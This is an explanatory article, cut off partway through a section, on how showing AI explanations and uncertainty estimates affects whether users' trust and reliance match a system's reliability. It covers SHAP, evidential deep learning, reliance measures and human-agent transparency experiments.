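# Showing users an AI system's explanations and its uncertainty to calibrate their trust

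## What trust calibration means and how studies measure it

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides. For example, a radiologist might read a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, or a loan officer might see a predicted risk of default before approving a loan. This helps only if the person can tell, at least some of the time, when to follow the recommendation. If they always follow it or always ignore it, either the person or the system contributes nothing to the decision. *Trust calibration* is the process by which a user's trust comes to match how reliable the system is. Researchers first studied it in people who worked with automated machinery, and by 2020 they had applied the idea to machine learning.

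Designers can help such a user mainly by explaining why the system produced an output and by showing how uncertain that output is.

### Trust and reliance

*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) proposes that users need both explanations and information about uncertainty. It defines trust narrowly, as the extent to which a person believes that the system's outputs are correct or useful for the goal at hand. Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, which has other causes besides trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, cutting workload and avoiding risk among them. For example, a nurse at the end of a double shift may doubt the triage software but follow it anyway because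 checking would take twenty minutes.

*Overreliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. These are called *misuse* and *disuse* in older work on automation.

Users may know roughly how often a system is right overall without knowing which of its outputs are wrong. For this reason, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, distinguish calibrating trust from raising it. Showing people that a system is highly accurate can make them trust every output more, including the wrong ones. To calibrate trust case by case, users need a *mental model*, a working idea of what the system can do, how it does it and where it fails. The hardest part to acquire is the system's *error boundary*, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, a user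 who knows that a model does badly on self-employed people can follow its advice on other people and think harder about these cases. The goal is *complementary performance*, in which the person and system together are more accurate than either alone.

### What an explanation contains

A *global* explanation describes how a system behaves across all cases, while a *local* explanation accounts for one output. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the task was to use a few facts about a person from the 1994 US census to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Many later studies use the same task. For their model, "marital status matters more than any other attribute" would be part of a global explanation. A local explanation would cover the model's prediction for one person, such as a 50-year-old married manager who works 40 hours a week.

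The most common local explanation is the *feature-importance explanation*, which shows how far each input pushed the output in one direction or the other. SHAP, a standard method for computing one, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's winnings among the players according to what each one adds.

An invented model with two attributes, marital status and occupation, shows the arithmetic. Its average prediction for everybody in the data is a 25% chance of a high income, and its prediction for one married manager is 70%. SHAP divides the 45-point difference between the two attributes. The model's average prediction is 40% for married people and 45% for managers. If marriage is revealed first, it adds 15 points (25 to 40), and occupation then adds 30 (40 to 70). If occupation is revealed first, it adds 20 points (25 to 45), and marriage then adds 25 (45 to 70). The order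 matters because the effect of each attribute in this model depends on the other. SHAP averages over the orders, so marriage gets (15 + 25)/2 = 20 points and occupation gets (30 + 20)/2 = 25. The starting value plus the two contributions equals the prediction exactly (25 + 20 + 25 = 70).

For a model with a set $N$ of $n$ attributes, the contribution of attribute $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

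where $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the attributes in $S$ have known values. The prediction itself is $\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i$, with $\phi_0$ the overall average. Eight attributes already allow 40,320 orders, so software relies on shortcuts.

Users normally see the contributions as bars. In Zhang and colleagues' study, orange bars showed contributions towards a high income and blue bars showed contributions towards a low one. An extra bar showed the base chance, and it was blue because an average person was unlikely to earn more than $50,000. The model predicted a high income if the orange bars added up to more than the blue ones.

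The bars describe how the model reached its answer, so 20 points for marriage does not mean that marrying raises anyone's pay. The bars also do not show whether the answer is right, because the contributions add up to 70% whether or not this manager earned the money. Researchers hoped that the bars would still warn users indirectly, because no attribute would stand out when the model had little basis for its answer.

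A *counterfactual explanation* instead states what change to the input would change the output or the confidence, for example, "had this person worked in farming, the prediction would have been a low income". Many recent systems put explanations into prose. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) took the three attributes with the largest SHAP contributions to each prediction and had GPT-4o turn them into a short rationale. Language models also generate a *reasoning trace*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. It reads like an explanation, but it may not reflect how the model computed the answer.

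### Confidence and uncertainty

A *confidence score* is the probability a system assigns to its output being correct. For a yes-or-no prediction, it runs from 50% to 100%, because a model that gives "yes" a 30% probability answers "no" with 70% confidence. Zhang and colleagues presented the score as a frequency, telling participants how many times out of 10 the model was right about people similar to the person in question.

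A system's confidence scores are *calibrated* when they match its observed accuracy, so that outputs with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time. This is a property of the system, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the user, and either can exist without the other. One user may ignore calibrated scores. Another may learn that an overconfident system is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%, and lower their trust to match.

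Scores can also be calibrated without helping users spot errors. For example, a system that is right in 75% of cases and gives every case a score of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user find the cases it got wrong.

A middling confidence score may reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty, and the score alone does not separate them. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, two people's census records can match on every attribute the model uses even though one person earned $60,000 and the other $40,000. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the system's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of an image classifier, which should report high aleatoric uncertainty for a familiar kind of picture that lacks the distinguishing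 details, and high epistemic uncertainty for a picture unlike anything in its training set.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most researchers test how this information affects users with some version of a *judge-advisor* experiment. The participant, as judge, answers alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured how appropriately people rely on AI advice, and 20 used this kind of sequence.

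Tsuchiya and Baba's trials are typical. The participant reads a profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction and rates their confidence from 1 to 7. They then see the advice with its written rationale and complete a check that they have read it. Finally, they make a final prediction and rate their confidence again. Researchers compare groups who see the advice in different forms, such as a prediction alone, a prediction with a score, or a prediction with bars.

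Participants' first answers, given before they see the advice, let researchers tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the system took its advice or already had the same answer. Raees and Papangelis found four studies that used a one-step design, in which participants see the advice from the start. This design is closer to how a lot of software works, but researchers can't count how often participants change their minds with it.

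The relative skill of the person and the model also matters. Tsuchiya and Baba chose tasks that people alone get right 60 to 70% of the time and paired them with models that were right on exactly 70%. Zhang and colleagues explain why a wide gap would mislead, using an earlier deception-detection experiment in which the system scored 87% and people scored 51%. Explanations raised participants' accuracy in that experiment, but they also made participants more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the system is so much more accurate than people, anything that makes them accept its advice more often improves their score.

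### What the measures count

Six measures recur throughout this literature.

| Measure | How researchers compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of all final answers that match the advice | Whether the advice was right, and whether the user would have given that answer anyway |
| Switch rate | Of the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, the share where the user moved to the advice | Whether the move helped |
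| Overreliance | Of the cases with wrong advice, the share where the user followed it | Good advice thrown away; a user who rejects everything scores a perfect zero |
| Underreliance | Of the cases with right advice, the share where the user rejected it | Bad advice accepted; a user who follows everything scores a perfect zero |
| Final accuracy | Share of final answers that are right | Whether a gain came from better judgement or just from more following |
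| Self-reported trust | Ratings on a questionnaire | What the user does, and whether the trust fits the case |

Some researchers count only cases where the advice could have made a difference. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the user ends up right, out of those where the user's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. If a participant starts out wrong on 20 such cases and corrects 12 of them, relative AI reliance is 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the user keeps the first answer, out of those where that answer was right and the advice was wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives both formulas, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both measures leave out every case where the user and the system agreed from the start, which may be most cases.

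Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definitions of over- and underreliance judge each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right, while the user has to decide on the probabilities. Following advice that had a 90% chance of being right is sensible, but it counts as overreliance if the advice turns out to be wrong. The usual definitions also give equal weight to cases where the user and the system were about equally likely to be right and cases where one was far more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the system when the two disagree, and they treat how well the person chooses when to do so as a separate quantity.

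### One hundred cases, two users

An invented example shows why that separation matters. An AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 75. Ana and Ben each follow its advice 80 times, and both rate their trust at 4 out of 5.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 60 | 72 |
| Follows wrong advice | 20 | 8 |
| Rejects right advice | 15 | 3 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 5 | 17 |
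| Final accuracy | 65% | 89% |
| Overreliance | 80% (20 of 25) | 32% (8 of 25) |
| Underreliance | 20% (15 of 75) | 4% (3 of 75) |

Ana and Ben have the same questionnaire score and the same agreement rate. Both look well calibrated overall, since they follow the system in 80% of cases and it is right in 75%. But Ana follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, 80%. On average, she would do as well by choosing at random, with an 80% chance of following the advice each time. Ben follows 96% of the right advice and 32% of the wrong advice, so his trust tracks whether the system is right in each case.

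By the usual count, Ana overrelies more than she underrelies, with 20 errors against 15, which suggests that she should follow the system less. Yet she would score 75% instead of 65% if she followed it every time. Guo and colleagues point to the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice score below the system alone, which is a sign that they rely on it too little, but most of their lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice.

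Their remedy is to split the loss. A user who followed the system exactly 80 times and chose the occasions perfectly would accept all 75 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and score 95. So following too often costs Ana and Ben 5 points each. Choosing the wrong occasions costs Ana a further 30 and Ben only 6. (An all-knowing user is a harsh yardstick. Guo and colleagues use a rational decision maker who sees only what the participants can see.)

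Real data can look much like Ana's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 on listings chosen so that the advice was right on exactly 75%. One group saw only an overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. Final accuracy was higher with the richer display (66.9% against 61.8%) because people followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), even though they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The drop in overriding was not statistically significant across the study's four displays, so the safe conclusion is that the extra information made people follow the advice more, with no sign that it helped them tell right advice from wrong. Both groups scored below the 75% they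 would have reached by accepting all the advice. Mishra and colleagues call final accuracy "appropriate reliance", a measure by which the richer display would look like a success.

### How consistently researchers use the terms

The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review take three different views of appropriate reliance. Ten take the "traditional" view, which considers only whether the user accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Ten use the relative measures, and two assess whether the system's influence helped or harmed the decision. The same event can have a different name under each view. If a user starts out wrong, receives right advice and switches to it, this is appropriate reliance on the traditional view, correct AI reliance on the relative view, and "beneficial over-reliance" on the influence view. The review is also inconsistent about overreliance. Its text counts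 any acceptance of wrong advice, while its list of formulas counts only right first answers that users changed to wrong ones.

Even a single study may need two denominators for a measure such as the switch rate. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to hand a case over without seeing the system's prediction. Their switch rate is a share of all trials, while everyone else's is a share of the trials where they disagreed with the system.

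"Trust" is defined even more loosely. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust. Only 21 defined the word, and they drew on nine different sources, the two most common being from research on automation and on organisations. Twenty-four of the 33 measured trust by self-report alone and two by behaviour alone. Self-report was also the most common measure in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026). Of the 57 studies in that review that measured trust, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 used a measure of calibration, with some using more than one.

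Trust questionnaires also have problems. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* argues that most validated scales mix up a person's trust with that person's opinion of the system's qualities. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* includes the likelihood of acting on a recommendation in its trust score, so the score partly measures intended reliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures people's stated willingness to use the system again and calls it intended reliance. Such statements are a weak substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

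Calibration has also been measured by self-report. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* correctly defines it as the fit between a person's trust and the system's capability, but asks users to judge that fit themselves because the study had no data on how well the systems performed. Ana, who sees nothing wrong with her rating of 4 out of 5, could score as high as Ben on that measure.

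## The case for showing both explanations and uncertainty

Someone who uses the same system for months can learn its error boundary by watching it fail. Tomsett and colleagues start from a setting that rules this out, a military operation by a quickly assembled coalition of several countries. Conditions change during the operation, so the data drift away from the models' training data. Nobody has time to clean and label enough new data for retraining, and the enemy may tamper with the data. Because the network is slow and unreliable, the software runs on scattered low-power devices, and the programs an analyst can reach depend on where the analyst is and how well the network is working. Some of these programs may belong to another country's forces, and the analyst may never have used them.

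An analyst in this position has to decide quickly how far to trust an unfamiliar system, and must do so again for each output because any of them could lead to a serious mistake. Tomsett and colleagues call this *rapid trust calibration*. The analyst can't build a mental model from experience in time, so they argue that the system must communicate its abilities and limits. Explanations would show users what the system has learned and how it uses that knowledge, and uncertainty estimates would show where that knowledge is lacking. The 2020 paper illustrates its argument with a scenario but reports no user experiment, and it leaves open what form the information should take.

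### The camouflage example

The argument for explanations rests on a mismatch between what developers train a model to do and what its users have to decide. In the scenario, a neural network identifies the types of enemy vehicles in camera images. The analyst wants to know how much of a threat the enemy force poses, which depends on what the vehicles can do, and the model has no information about that. It will tend to confuse vehicles that look alike, even if they carry very different weapons. An explanation that highlights the visual features behind an output can alert the analyst to the risk of such a mix-up.

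In one case, the camera spots a vehicle, the model classifies it, and the explanation shows that the model focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different types of vehicle, and so concludes that the model may be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty would give no warning here, because the pattern appeared many times in the model's training data.

Later the camera captures a vehicle with a pattern that the enemy has only just introduced, which is new to both the analyst and the model. A model that can estimate epistemic uncertainty should report a high value for this picture, and the analyst then knows not to rely on the classification. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst. The network converts each picture into a point in an internal space, and if a picture is unlike any in the training data, the location of its point may mean nothing.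 An explanation of the output may then be meaningless too, but look the same as any other explanation.

These are two of the four possible combinations. The table describes a user who doubts an output whenever the display gives them a reason to.

| Reasoning in the explanation | Epistemic uncertainty | Sees only the explanation | Sees only the uncertainty | Sees both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sound | Low | Follows | Follows | Follows |
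| Looks unsound (familiar camouflage) | Low | Doubts | Follows | Doubts |
| Looks sound (new camouflage) | High | Follows | Doubts | Doubts |
| Looks unsound | High | Doubts | Doubts | Doubts |

Tomsett and colleagues call their scenario "somewhat contrived and overly simplified", and parts of it do favour the proposal. The explanation helps with the familiar camouflage only because the analyst already knows that the pattern doesn't indicate the vehicle type. Someone without that knowledge might find the highlighted camouflage convincing. With the new camouflage, the uncertainty estimate is indispensable only if the explanation wrongly highlights something other than the pattern. By then the analyst has learned that the model relies on camouflage, so an explanation that highlighted an unfamiliar pattern would itself be a warning.

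Showing both also has a drawback that the scenario leaves out. A user who follows the advice only when neither display gives a warning will reject more outputs than a user with one display, and some of those outputs will be right. A model that relies on camouflage to identify vehicles, for example, will still get many of them right.

Suppose a model identifies 80 of 100 vehicles correctly. Of its 20 errors, 8 come with a suspicious explanation, 8 with high uncertainty and 4 with no warning. Each type of warning also appears on 10 correct outputs, and no output has both. The analyst accepts the 64 outputs without a warning, of which 60 are right, and judges the other 36 without relying on the model. An analyst who gets 70% of those right ends up with about 85 correct answers, 5 more than by following the model every time. One who gets only half right ends up with 78 and would have done better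 to ignore the warnings. The model was right on 20 of the 36 outputs with warnings (56%), so the warnings help only an analyst who can beat that figure, whether through expertise or by checking another source.

The same reasoning applies to medicine, where Tomsett and colleagues imagine a radiologist who compares the system's explanation with what a specialist would look for. The radiologist would learn from high epistemic uncertainty that the patient differs from those in the training data, which is likely when a hospital buys a system trained on patients elsewhere.

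### How a classifier can report ignorance

The proposal needs a model that can distinguish unfamiliar pictures from ambiguous ones, which an ordinary neural network classifier can't do. Its last step, softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. A classifier trained only on trucks and tanks will divide the 100% between those two classes even when the picture shows a cow. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same limitation in probabilistic logic, which cannot express "I don't know". *Subjective logic* addresses this by adding an explicit quantity for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

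*Evidential learning* applies this to neural networks, and it is one of the methods that Tomsett and colleagues consider promising. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced it. (Lance Kaplan is also an author of the 2020 proposal.) They remove the softmax step and have the network produce an amount of evidence $e_k$, zero or more, for each of the $K$ classes. Four short formulas do the rest:

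$$\alpha_k=e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ and $u$ is the model's ignorance, which falls from 1 with no evidence towards 0 as evidence accumulates. For a model that distinguishes trucks from tanks, $K=2$.

| Evidence for truck and tank | $S$ | Probability of truck | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
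| 50 and 50 | 102 | 50% | 0.02 |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 80 and 8 | 90 | 90% | 0.02 |
| 8 and 0 | 10 | 90% | 0.2 |

The model gives a probability of 50% for evidence of both (50, 50) and (0, 0), but for different reasons. A picture with (50, 50) strongly resembles both the trucks and the tanks in the training data, to the same degree. Its uncertainty is aleatoric, and the analyst might ask for a sharper picture. A picture with (0, 0) resembles nothing in the training data, so its uncertainty is epistemic and the 50% carries no information. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024) calls these situations "balanced and certain" and "balanced and uncertain". The lower rows of the table show that a high confidence score can hide the same difference.

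The numbers $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which assigns a density to every possible set of class probabilities $\mathbf p$:

$$D(\mathbf p\mid\boldsymbol\alpha)=\frac{1}{B(\boldsymbol\alpha)}\prod_{k=1}^{K}p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$$

where $B(\boldsymbol\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total equal 1. With evidence of (50, 50), about 95% of the distribution lies between a 40% and a 60% chance of a truck. With (0, 0) it is flat, so every chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) links the centre of this distribution to aleatoric uncertainty and its spread to epistemic uncertainty.

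Tomsett and colleagues cite research suggesting that people already use different words for the two kinds of uncertainty. People say "sure" or "confident" when they mean gaps in their knowledge, and "chance" or "probability" when they mean randomness. A display could do the same by reporting "50% chance of a truck" separately from "not sure: unfamiliar picture".

### Limits of the ignorance score

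The 1 in $\alpha_k=e_k+1$ is a convention. If developers added 10 to each class, evidence of (50, 50) would give an ignorance of 20/120, or 0.17, rather than 0.02. The even split between classes is also a convention. *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) uses the more general formula $\alpha_k=e_k+Ka_k$, in which $a_k$ is a *base rate*, the probability that class $k$ receives when there is no evidence. If 90% of the vehicles in a region are trucks, a developer might reasonably set the base rates to 0.9 and 0.1. A picture that provided no evidence would then get a 90% probability of being a truck and an ignorance of 1. A user who saw only the 90% would mistake it for a confident identification.

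A more serious problem lies in how the network learns what counts as evidence. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), an evaluation of uncertainty estimates in binary classifiers, describes the aim of the training as giving high uncertainty to inputs without evidence. Training minimises a loss of this form:

$$L=\sum_i\Bigl[\,\sum_k y_{ik}\bigl(\psi(S_i)-\psi(\alpha_{ik})\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(D(\mathbf p\mid\tilde{\boldsymbol\alpha}_i)\,\|\,D(\mathbf p\mid 1,\dots,1)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

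The sum runs over the training pictures $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The fitting term, which contains $\psi$ (the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm), falls as the network puts more evidence on the correct class. The KL term penalizes evidence for the wrong classes. It measures how far the Dirichlet distribution is from flat once the evidence for the correct class is removed ($\tilde{\boldsymbol\alpha}$). The developer chooses the penalty's weight, $\lambda$.

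The penalty's weight, $\lambda$, matters a great deal. Suppose half the pictures in a batch show trucks and half show tanks, but all are too blurred to tell apart. The fitting term averages 1.00 per picture with no evidence on either side and 0.70 with 50 units on each side. More evidence always lowers this term, so only the penalty limits the amount of evidence. Both terms are summed over the training pictures, so ten times as many pictures of the same kind would multiply both by ten and leave the loss-minimising amount of evidence unchanged. For these pictures, the ignorance score therefore depends on $\lambda$ and doesn't shrink as the data grow. Since epistemic uncertainty is by definition the kind that more data can reduce, the score is at best a rough stand-in for it.

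The loss also covers only pictures in the training set, so it doesn't determine the network's output for an unfamiliar camouflage pattern, the case that matters most for the proposal. Tomsett and colleagues discuss a version of the method that generates artificial unfamiliar pictures and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them, but this makes training more complicated. Among the alternatives, Bayesian methods treat the model's parameters as uncertain and usually have to sample many versions of them, which makes each prediction slower. Gaussian processes, another way to represent uncertainty about what a model has learned, scale badly to inputs as large as pictures.

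Developers can't easily check any of these estimates. They can test a confidence score by counting how often the model is right, but they have no such count for ignorance. Tomsett and colleagues point out that high ignorance values come largely from the assumptions a model starts with.

They are just as open about the problems with explanations. Some of the many methods that explain a neural network after the fact fail basic sanity checks, so an explanation may look sound even when the model's reasoning was not. They also want a system to explain why it is uncertain, which other researchers have since developed into a separate proposal.

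### What happens when an unsure system explains itself

Nine years before the proposal, Lim and Dey found a reason for caution in a large controlled experiment on two *context-aware* applications, which use sensors to infer a person's situation and act on it. One inferred the user's location and the other inferred nearby sounds. Lim and Dey varied how certain the applications were and whether they explained themselves. Explanations improved people's impressions of an application with high certainty, but worsened them when an application did the right thing while displaying low certainty. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) summarize the finding in terms of trust, saying that displaying high uncertainty lowers it even when the system has behaved correctly.

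Whether this counts as harm depends on the goal. It is a problem for a company that wants people to keep using its application. For trust calibration, though, thinking less of a very uncertain system may be sensible, since a system with a stated confidence of 55% will often be right but still deserves little trust. Lim and Dey's result concerns impressions, so it doesn't show whether people would have made worse decisions. It does mean that designers can't assume users will like an honest display.

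Wang and colleagues studied explanations that are themselves uncertain. A feature-importance explanation is computed as if every input were exact, but sensors are noisy. In their example, a model rates a wine whose alcohol content is known only to within one percentage point. One design showed each input's contribution as a bar, with the resulting spread around it. Another shrank the bars for unreliable inputs and moved some of the weight to reliable ones, so alcohol's contribution fell from +2.5 to +1.3. The researchers told users about the adjustment and let them switch back to the original bars.

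Showing the spread helped people understand the system, but it slowed them down and didn't improve their decisions. Shrinking the bars, so that the software had dealt with some of the uncertainty for them, improved their trust, confidence and decision quality. This experiment is some evidence against the view that users should simply be shown all the uncertainty.

### Adding reasoning and then uncertainty to a display

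The closest thing to a test of the proposal came from military research on drones and other unmanned vehicles. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, divides the information a software agent can show its operator into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen, its likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those projections. Chen and colleagues expect trust to fall when this information reveals that the agent is unreliable.

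Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, asked participants to direct a group of unmanned vehicles through a series of missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as the alternative. Every participant worked with three displays, for eight missions each:

- The basic display gave only the plans.
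- The reasoning display added the factors behind the recommendation, such as speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart.
- The uncertainty display kept the reasoning and marked what the agent didn't know. It made the relevant parts of the chart and the vehicle icons see-through, and added statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

With each display, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions because of outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the rates. The last column below combines them, using five right and three wrong recommendations.

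| Display | Followed right recommendations | Rejected wrong recommendations | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| With reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing the agent's reasoning made people better at both tasks. Adding its uncertainty made almost no difference to how often they followed right recommendations (the 2-point gain was not statistically significant), but it cut overreliance from 33% to 19%. The 2020 proposal would predict this pattern. Following the agent more often can't explain it, since always choosing Plan A would have produced only 62.5% correct decisions. Participants didn't take longer to decide with the fuller displays, nor did they report a heavier workload.

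Two features of the experiment limit how far it supports the proposal. First, the information behind the displays was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. That can't be guaranteed with a trained model, especially in the fast-changing settings that Tomsett and colleagues have in mind. Second, participants saw uncertainty only alongside reasoning. Without a group that saw uncertainty alone, it is impossible to tell whether the reasoning still had any effect once uncertainty was added. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review from 2022, found that every study in its sample added information to its displays cumulatively in this way.

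Related experiments gave mixed results. In one that Bhaskara reviews, trust rose when a robot's display included its reasoning and predicted outcomes, but the gain disappeared when the display also included uncertainty. Operators' grasp of the situation followed a similar pattern. In another, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations for rerouting a convoy when the agent gave its reasons, but this benefit disappeared when the researchers added the time at which the agent had received its information. Bhaskara suspects that some operators had too much to look at. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise report from two studies that adding uncertainty did not raise trust further.

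Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, repeated the three-step design with a base-defense task. Performance and trust calibration were better with the more informative displays, as in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, but this time people took longer to respond. A few extra seconds may not matter to a radiologist, but they could matter to the analysts for whom the proposal was written, who are assumed to work under time pressure.

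An experiment from October 2024 came closer to separating the effects of explanations and uncertainty. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants chose the best vehicle for each mission with advice that was right 75% of the time. Everyone used both a sparse display and a fuller one that also showed how the software had made its calculations. Half of them also saw the software's confidence. People used the advice more accurately with the fuller display, but the confidence information did not improve their accuracy. This supports showing explanations and counts against the assumption that adding an uncertainty estimate will help further, at least when the estimate is a confidence score, which gives the user less information than a note about a condition such as fog. The fuller display also drew on all three of the Army laboratory's levels, so it included more than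 an explanation.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), varied whether the software recommended a vehicle. Extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people without one seemed to study the information more closely. The researchers had expected it to help most when people had to work out the answer for themselves. In these vehicle tasks, explanatory detail seems to help people check an answer more than it helps them find one. However, Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit from explanations when people predicted incomes.

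## The case that a confidence score is enough

If explanations don't help people decide when to follow a system, designers could leave them out and show only a confidence score. Suppose a loan officer expects an applicant to repay, but the model predicts a default. One of them must be wrong, and to decide on the loan, the officer needs to know which is more likely to be right.

Let $c$ be the model's chance of being right about this applicant and $h$ the officer's. If the two make their errors independently, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

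$$P(\text{model right}\mid\text{disagree})=\frac{c(1-h)}{c(1-h)+h(1-c)}$$

This is above one half whenever $c$ is greater than $h$, so the officer should side with whichever of the two is more likely to be right. An officer who judges 70% of such applicants correctly should follow the model when its score is 85%, because the model will be right in 71% of their disagreements. At a score of 55%, the model will be right in only 34% of them, so the officer should overrule it.

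A calibrated confidence score gives the officer $c$ directly. With only an explanation, the officer has to guess $c$ from how convincing the reasons look, and a wrong answer can come with convincing reasons. Whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic doesn't matter for this choice, which depends only on the overall chance of error.

The other argument that a confidence score is enough is that explanations mostly persuade. If they make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right, they make calibration worse. Most of the evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study and a larger one published a year later. Both teams found that the explanations they tested added little, but neither concluded that a confidence score is enough, and both called for better explanations.

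### The income experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned nine people to each of eight conditions, which combined three choices:

- Participants either saw the model's confidence score or didn't.
- They either saw its prediction or had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing it.
- The model either used all eight attributes or lacked marital status, the most important one. In the second case, participants knew that they had information the model lacked.

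The researchers wanted people and the model to be similarly skilled, but few people can guess a stranger's income from census data. So they added a hint to each attribute, showing how many people out of 10 with that value earned more than $50,000 (5 for managers, for example). Participants practised on 20 profiles with feedback and then judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 for each wrong one. The 40 profiles included eight from each of five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. This set had more uncertain cases than a random sample would, which lowered the model's accuracy from about 84% to 75%. Participants alone were right 65% of the time.

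Without scores, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whether it was nearly certain or close to guessing. With scores (worded as "correct *N* times out of 10"), they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%. The scores also worked for participants who couldn't see the prediction, which is a harder test because they had to accept the model's answer without knowing what it was. Knowing that the model had no data on marital status made no difference to how often people switched, which was reasonable because the model was almost as accurate without it (83%).

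Participants' trust rose and fell with the model's confidence once they could see it, but the scores mostly made them follow the model more. The scores made little difference between 50% and 80% confidence, and participants seemed to switch to the model's answer less often than people without scores only when confidence was below 60%.

The confidence scores did not make people more accurate, apparently because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants. The researchers took this to mean that calibrating trust was not enough to improve decisions.

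Next, Zhang and colleagues tested the chart of orange and blue bars. Nine new participants saw the model's predictions and the bars but no scores. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment who had seen the same model's predictions, one with scores and one without. People with the bars switched at about the same rate whatever the model's confidence, much like the group with neither aid. The group with scores switched more often than either. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups, and if anything it was lower with the bars.

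This is weak evidence against explanations in general. With nine people in a group, only a large effect would be visible. The researchers also recruited the chart group separately instead of assigning people to all three groups at random, and they tested only one chart design. They never showed the bars and the score together, so we can't learn from this experiment whether bars add anything for someone who already has a score. The results do suggest that scores affect trust far more than these bars do, since the effect of the scores was visible even in groups this small.

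### How a chart can hide low confidence

In principle, participants could have worked out the model's confidence from the bars. An invented example shows why few would have managed it.

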